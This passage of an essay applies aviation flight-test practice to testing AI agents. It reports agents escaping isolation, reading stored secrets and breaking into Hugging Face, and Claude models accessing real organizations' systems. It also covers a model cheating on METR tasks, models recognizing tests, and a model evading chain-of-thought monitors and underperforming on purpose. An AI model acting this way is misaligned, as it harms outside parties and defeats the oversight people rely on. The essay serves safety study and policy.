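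### Approval from outside the company

In US certification testing, the person who approves a medium-risk flight test must not have helped plan it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. This separates advice from approval, but everyone who recommends or approves works for the company that wants to go ahead.

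In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to bring in outside evaluators with access like an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this matters because outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. The Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so a check at release would have come too late.

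Anthropic has gone further so far. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) reports that a METR team has begun work with employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Accenture, the consulting firm Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, is less clearly independent. It already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, which also pays for its evaluation work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

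OpenAI announced its program on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists each firm's task. METR will examine alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against their developers. It will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests in a six-week pilot, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

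Critics replied that this isn't what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the partners credible and the investigations valuable, but thinks the program doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

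The restrictions matter because outsiders need to find problems the company hasn't noticed. The G650's two unexplained rolls were in Gulfstream's records, and an outside engineer would have needed those records, and probably to talk with the crews, to question the official explanation. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers will be able to tell a check that found no problems from one that never took place.

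Even with full access, an evaluator wouldn't have the authority to approve or block a step. An FAA safety officer can stop a flight by refusing to sign, but the companies have described evaluators who assess and publish. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on actual decisions. A company could give the findings more influence by writing down, before a training run starts, which ones would stop it.

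## Judging whether the method carries over to AI agents

Stopping rules and outside evaluators help only if taking small steps makes the test safer. In aviation, small steps make a test safer when danger grows with the variable the crew is raising, the crew can measure a warning sign, and the crew can turn back. Evidence about AI agents from 2025 and 2026 bears on all three conditions.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

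AI companies raise training compute in planned amounts, and according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), capability has improved predictably with computation and data for six years. Individual abilities improve less regularly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, which models became much better at once people prompted them to work step by step, rather than gradually as they grew. A team that had cleared a model for some task before that discovery would have needed to retest it, even though the model had not changed.

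Some jumps in measured performance come from how researchers score it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows how a pass mark can make a smoothly rising score look like a sudden jump. Long tasks have the same effect, because one wrong step can spoil the result. The table assumes a task of 20 steps, with the same chance of success on each.

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
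|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 85% | 4% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

An agent that improves from 90 to 99 percent on single steps goes from usually failing the task to usually completing it.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many reported jumps were artifacts of this kind. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts that they plotted the same results with continuous measures and found mostly smooth curves, though they accepted that some real jumps could exist. The same paper found that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time in small models. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites experiments by Du and colleagues in which a tipping point remained after they switched to continuous metrics. The choice of metric therefore seems to explain some of the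 jumps but not all.

Even a jump in performance that comes from an all-or-nothing metric can be dangerous, because a break-in either succeeds or fails. But if success on single steps rises smoothly, a team can measure it and predict the jump, much as flight-test engineers extrapolate the flutter margin because it falls more evenly than damping. To do this, the team would have to know in advance which steps the dangerous task involves.

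In one well-studied case, the overall measure showed almost no sign of a sharp change in ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how language models learn to continue a repeated sequence by looking back at what followed the last time. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022, the parts that do this formed within a narrow window, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens (pieces of words) of training. The models' ability to learn from their input improved sharply in the same window, but the training loss, which measures overall error, showed only a small bump.

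Researchers are starting to forecast particular abilities successfully over small increases in training compute. The same survey reports a method by Snell and colleagues that gives small models extra training on a task and measures how much earlier the ability appears. They could then predict whether it would have appeared in models trained with up to four times as much compute. Anthropic's 2023 policy required new tests at that interval, so such a forecast could cover one step between tests. The method only works for abilities that researchers have already thought to look for.

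Planners also lack a good chart of past AI progress. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) found that few records link a system's capability to the resources behind it, and that new versions of a benchmark did not always keep the same scale. Flutter engineers would have a similar problem if half their damping values were recorded without an airspeed.

### Changes in behavior and uneven skill

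A small change in training data can alter a model's behavior well beyond the subject of that data. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model trained on narrow bad examples, such as insecure computer code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Rao, Gong and colleagues reproduced this in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) by training a model on risky financial advice. They asked it eight harmless questions, 50 times each, at regular points during training. Harmful answers rose steeply soon after training began.

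About 40 examples of safe advice then seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned when the researchers tried to misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model a second time. A sudden internal change, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, also didn't consistently track behavior. The evidence for a sudden onset is stronger than the evidence for either an easy recovery or an internal warning sign. The experiment used one model and artificial training data, so it is weak evidence of how often such changes happen in ordinary development.

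An agent's skill is also uneven across tasks. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes an experiment with 758 consultants. Those who used a model did much better on tasks it could handle, and worse on a task of similar difficulty that it couldn't. A planner who orders an agent's tasks by how hard people find them may therefore schedule a dangerous one early.

Reliability has also improved more slowly than ability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compared agents released over 24 months and found only small improvements in overall reliability, which includes whether an agent gets the same result each time and still works under changed conditions. A higher benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that an agent is ready for the next step.

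### A time horizon of 11, 71 or more than 270 hours

A warning has to be measurable, and even the length of task an agent can handle has become hard to measure. METR usually measures it with the 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same setup.

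| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably |

GPT-5.6's time horizon is 11.3 hours by METR's standard count and 270 hours if cheating counts as success. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the first figure about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and the second at nearly seven full-time working weeks. If a company wanted to clear the model for 40-hour tasks, those tasks would be more than three times as long as the first horizon but about a seventh as long as the second. METR considered none of the figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model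 was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

METR found it reassuring that the model cheated and concealed things fairly openly and that OpenAI caught and reported it, which suggests that OpenAI would also catch more serious faults. METR added that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Some of the incidents OpenAI had shared already involved attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence.

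An improved damping value is usually a good sign, unless the crew shook the aircraft too weakly to get a reliable measurement. When an AI model's record improves, evaluators always need to check whether the tests were demanding enough to reveal problems.

### Models that recognize a test

A model can avoid detection without an elaborate plan by behaving differently whenever it recognizes a test. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the share of cases in which a model's reasoning mentioned being tested rose from about 2 percent to 20.6 percent during one OpenAI training run aimed at capability. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a larger rise for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 20 to 80 percent over its training. The tests differed, so the two models' figures aren't directly comparable.

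These figures count only what a model writes down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) also examined six models whose internal workings are public. In all six, a simple measurement of internal activity could separate test questions from real users' requests better than chance. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers gave no sign that the model had recognized a test. The questions that this measurement rated most test-like were mostly not the ones where the model mentioned a test. A team that searches answers for the word "test" will therefore miss much of what the internal measurement detects.

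Li and colleagues asked 12 models directly whether each of 746 records of conversations and coding sessions came from a test or from real use. Tests made up 413 of the records and real use 333. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

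This shows what models can do when someone asks, which Li and colleagues treat as an upper limit on what models do unprompted. The method also relies on the models answering honestly, which nobody has tested. The real cases came from public sources and may not resemble a company's traffic.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's behavior changes when it recognizes a test. In some experiments described in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model acted covertly, while others on publicly available reasoning models found at most small effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) nevertheless calls evaluation awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument". Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to assess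 a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

The refund agent shows what is at stake for a gate. Suppose the agent makes no mistakes in tests it recognizes, and the shop has 3,000 clean test results. If it recognizes a share r of the tests, only the others count as evidence, and the upper bound on its failure rate becomes

3 / (3,000 × (1 − r))

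If the agent recognizes none of the tests (r = 0), the bound is 0.1 percent. It rises to 0.5 percent if the agent recognizes 80 percent of them, and to 10 percent if it recognizes 99 percent. If the agent recognizes every test, no number of tests gives a bound. The shop can avoid most of this problem by checking real refunds during the 24-hour wait, since there is no test to recognize. A developer can't check for dangerous behavior this way on live systems, and has to stage tests for it.

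### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Reading it is the closest thing developers have to a damping measurement, because it may reveal a plan to break a rule before the model acts on it. OpenAI uses automated monitors to read this text and estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had improved the system with hindsight from that incident, so the estimate may be too favorable.

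Monitoring a model's written reasoning is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform undetected, and it sometimes evaded them on sabotage tasks.

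OpenAI says these results come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade. Astra looks better behaved than its predecessor in ordinary use. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior.

METR had described fewer visible faults combined with weaker monitoring as a reason for concern. This combination doesn't show that Astra hides anything, since better training would also reduce the flags. A team can separate the two explanations by telling the model to misbehave in a known number of cases and counting how many the monitor catches, just as the shop adds known mistakes to its staff's queue. The halved count means much less if the catch rate also fell by half. Even with this test, a model may misbehave more or less skillfully when told to than when acting on its own.

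Astra uses looped Transformers, which run information through the same network layers repeatedly. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, which could lead other companies to build models whose reasoning people can't read at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard.

Researchers hope to read a model's internal activity instead. In some small models, the parts that support an ability form before the ability shows in behavior, which could give a useful warning. But according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, nearly all of this evidence is retrospective. Researchers found the ability first and then searched saved versions of the model for its precursor. The evidence for NASA's corrected flutterometer was also retrospective.

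### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for a way to succeed at their assigned tasks. They first escaped the environment meant to isolate them and reached the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) show that there had been many chances to stop.

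| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team noticed an agent using an unauthorized message board, and agents on the internet without permission | The significance didn't reach the leaders who handled the July 5 problem |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff decided that the test didn't need to stop |
| July 4 to 8 | Agents' activity caused an outage | Removed some of their access, rebuilt the affected system and resumed testing |
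| July 8 | Agents regained internet access and rebuilt the message board | Didn't notice |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Didn't notice |
| July 19 and 20 | A security alert led to the agents' activity | Began stopping the tests, and connected the activity to Hugging Face |

This case partly supports the build-up method, because the danger grew over time. OpenAI later searched the records of a training run that contributed to the main model and found rising rates of probing for forbidden access and of unauthorized communication. There were signs for almost eight weeks before anyone stopped the tests. Like Gulfstream after the two unexplained rolls, OpenAI had the evidence and continued without understanding it.

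The retreat in early July also failed. OpenAI repaired a computer system, but the agents still tended to look for ways around their limits, and they were back on the internet the day the repair was finished. Under the rule that a program returns to the last step whose evidence still holds, the company should have gone back to testing those models in stricter isolation.

The test was also a poorly chosen step. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without many of the safeguards in the versions its customers use. A later evaluation found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could be more than 100 times lower with the customers' setup. The X-56A team also switched off its protection, but at first only below the flutter speed and for one cycle of vibration. OpenAI's agents worked for a long time on a set of 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those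 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the incident. A gentler sequence would have started with solvable tasks, limited effort and an accepted way to give up.

Stopping a run is also much easier than undoing its effects. Some agents copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. According to Axios, agents also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. A knock-it-off call is of little use if the agent under test can access the system used to send it.

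### Six runs that reached real organizations

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic found them on July 23 and 24, and the two organizations it could reach had not noticed the access. One incident affected 15 outside systems within about an hour.

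Six in 141,006 is about 1 run in 23,500. If such runs were spread evenly, a team that checked 3,000 would have about a 12 percent chance of seeing one, and it would need to check about 70,000 for a 95 percent chance. These figures are rough, because four of the six came from the same scenario and all of them depended on a faulty setup. Jones and colleagues, whom *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites, have found a way to forecast rare harmful answers for up to 1,000 times as many requests as testers tried. Such a forecast is more useful when later requests resemble the tested ones, and the tested ones don't include setup errors that nobody knows about.

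Because of a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Anthropic had incorrectly told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The models mistook real systems for parts of the exercise and so behaved worse than normal, whereas the usual worry is that a model may behave better when it recognizes a test.

The three models also reacted differently to signs that the systems were real. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognized in all four of its runs that it was dealing with a real company, and continued. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its action would be a real attack if the internet were real, then convinced itself that the internet wasn't real. An internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped on its own. Anthropic finds this encouraging but warns that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

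A crew can see on the airspeed indicator when it has passed the planned speed. Anthropic didn't know for about three months that its models had crossed a limit, so it had no reason to retreat. The effective defense would have been to check, before the tests began, that the environment was closed.

### The argument that there may be no second try

The damage in 2026 was limited, and both companies could repair their procedures. The strongest argument against relying on steps is that this won't always be possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, made this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022). At some level of ability, an AI system that pursues the wrong goals could kill everyone, leaving nobody to correct the mistake. Tests on weaker systems can't fully show what a system will do at that level, because the weaker systems were never able to cause such harm.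 The first attempt at that level therefore has to succeed.

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, makes a related argument in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). Engineers usually build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. If that works for AI, they will probably solve its problems, so the greatest danger is in cases where it doesn't work, because the AI's abilities grow too fast, it hides its faults, or nobody notices them. Build-up is also iterative, so on this view it is least reliable in the most dangerous cases.

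Aviation's record gives the argument some force. Investigators discovered the weakness in the Comet's cabin after two airliners had broken up, and the Bell 525's vibration first appeared on the flight that destroyed the aircraft. NASA had a spare aircraft when it tested the X-56A. Flight testing became safer partly because people learned from fatal accidents, which is possible only if others survive.

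The strongest reply is that gradual use exposes faults while they are small. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued for releasing successively more powerful systems so that the company and society could learn from each. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), it described very capable AI as one point in a series of systems rather than a sudden change. If so, lessons from one system should largely apply to the next.

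Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, gave a more careful version of the reply in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepted that the critical attempt has to work the first time, but argued that people can still learn from earlier failures.

The July incident is good evidence for Christiano's point. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and extended its monitoring in response, and it led Anthropic to find breaches it had missed for months. Both companies learned from the incident, and the harm was small enough for them to bear.

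But this reply doesn't answer Yudkowsky's claim about the last step. The main question is whether a system able to cause irreparable harm will still show its faults at the milder steps. In 2026 the faults were easy to see once someone looked, because agents wrote in their reasoning that what they were doing was probably unauthorized, and did it anyway. Astra has better control over its written reasoning, which makes the reply somewhat weaker for the next model. If the trend continues, a clean record at one step will give less and less reason to take the next.

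Flight testers and AI developers can partly avoid this problem by not relying on the track record where failure would be irreparable. Engineers calculate the aircraft's behavior in the 15 percent beyond the dive speed instead of flying there. AI developers have no calculation of comparable quality, so before taking the same kind of step they would have to wait or have containment that works whatever the model tries.

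### Damage that builds up with use

Fatigue destroyed the Comet although no flight was harsher than earlier ones, and a team that checked speed and altitude missed the growing cracks. Something similar happened in the July incident. Each test run was supposed to be separate, but agents left messages that later agents found, and the shared store of discoveries grew over weeks. In another run on July 19, a different model used material that earlier agents had left behind to give itself administrator access. A team that judged each run on its own would have missed this accumulation.

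The comparison also applies, mostly as an analogy, to the people around an agent. Suppose the refund shop has run at 10,000 requests a day for a year. At 2 minutes each, handling them by hand would take about 333 hours a day, or some 42 full-time staff. Checking 500 takes about 17 hours, or two people. If the shop has let the other 40 go, it can return to step 1 only by turning customers away. With each day of good performance, the staff cut looks more sensible and returning to step 1 gets harder.

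There is some direct evidence of lost skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations that doctors at four Polish centers did without AI, before and after the centers introduced an AI aid. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of these examinations before and 22.4 percent after. The study was observational, so some other change over those months may explain the drop. It also concerns doctors reading images, and supervising an agent may be different. In a case closer to supervising an agent, Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, but that could be tiredness more than lost skill.

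After the Comet, regulators required a separate fatigue test and later a limit on the number of flights. A shop could similarly have its staff handle a day's requests without the agent every few months, and record their speed and errors. If they can no longer manage, the shop can't easily go back to working without the agent, and should treat that as a reason not to raise the refund limit. Testers could also clear away everything one agent run leaves behind before starting the next, and check that it is gone.

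### Which parts of build-up carry over

| Element of build-up | Does it carry over? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Starting small and raising one limit at a time | Yes | It limits the loss from a surprise, whatever the cause |
| Predicting results in writing, and stopping on an unexplained one | Yes | It needs no physical theory, and would have stopped OpenAI's tests by June |
| Approval by someone who didn't plan the step | Yes | Schedule pressure affects both fields |
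| Automatic limits separate from the thing under test | Yes, if the agent can't reach them | They work without anyone understanding the fault |
| Ordering steps from mild to severe | With changes | Human difficulty is a poor guide, so planners should order by possible harm and by how easily they can undo it |
| Shaking the structure to reveal weak damping | With changes | Testers have to disguise their tests, plant known faults and measure how many the monitors catch |
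| The knock-it-off call | With changes | Agents can act unnoticed for days, so containment has to be in place before the test and stopping has to be automatic |
| Returning to the last step that still holds | With changes | The team must also remove what earlier runs left behind and keep people able to do the work |
| Separate tests for damage that grows with use | With changes | The damage may be in the staff or the shared systems |
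| Calculating a margin beyond the last tested point | No | No theory predicts a model's behavior as well as engineers can predict flutter |
| Assuming that the test doesn't change the result | No | Models can often tell a test from real use |
| Accepting the loss of a test article | Not where harm could be irreparable | Nobody could use the lesson |
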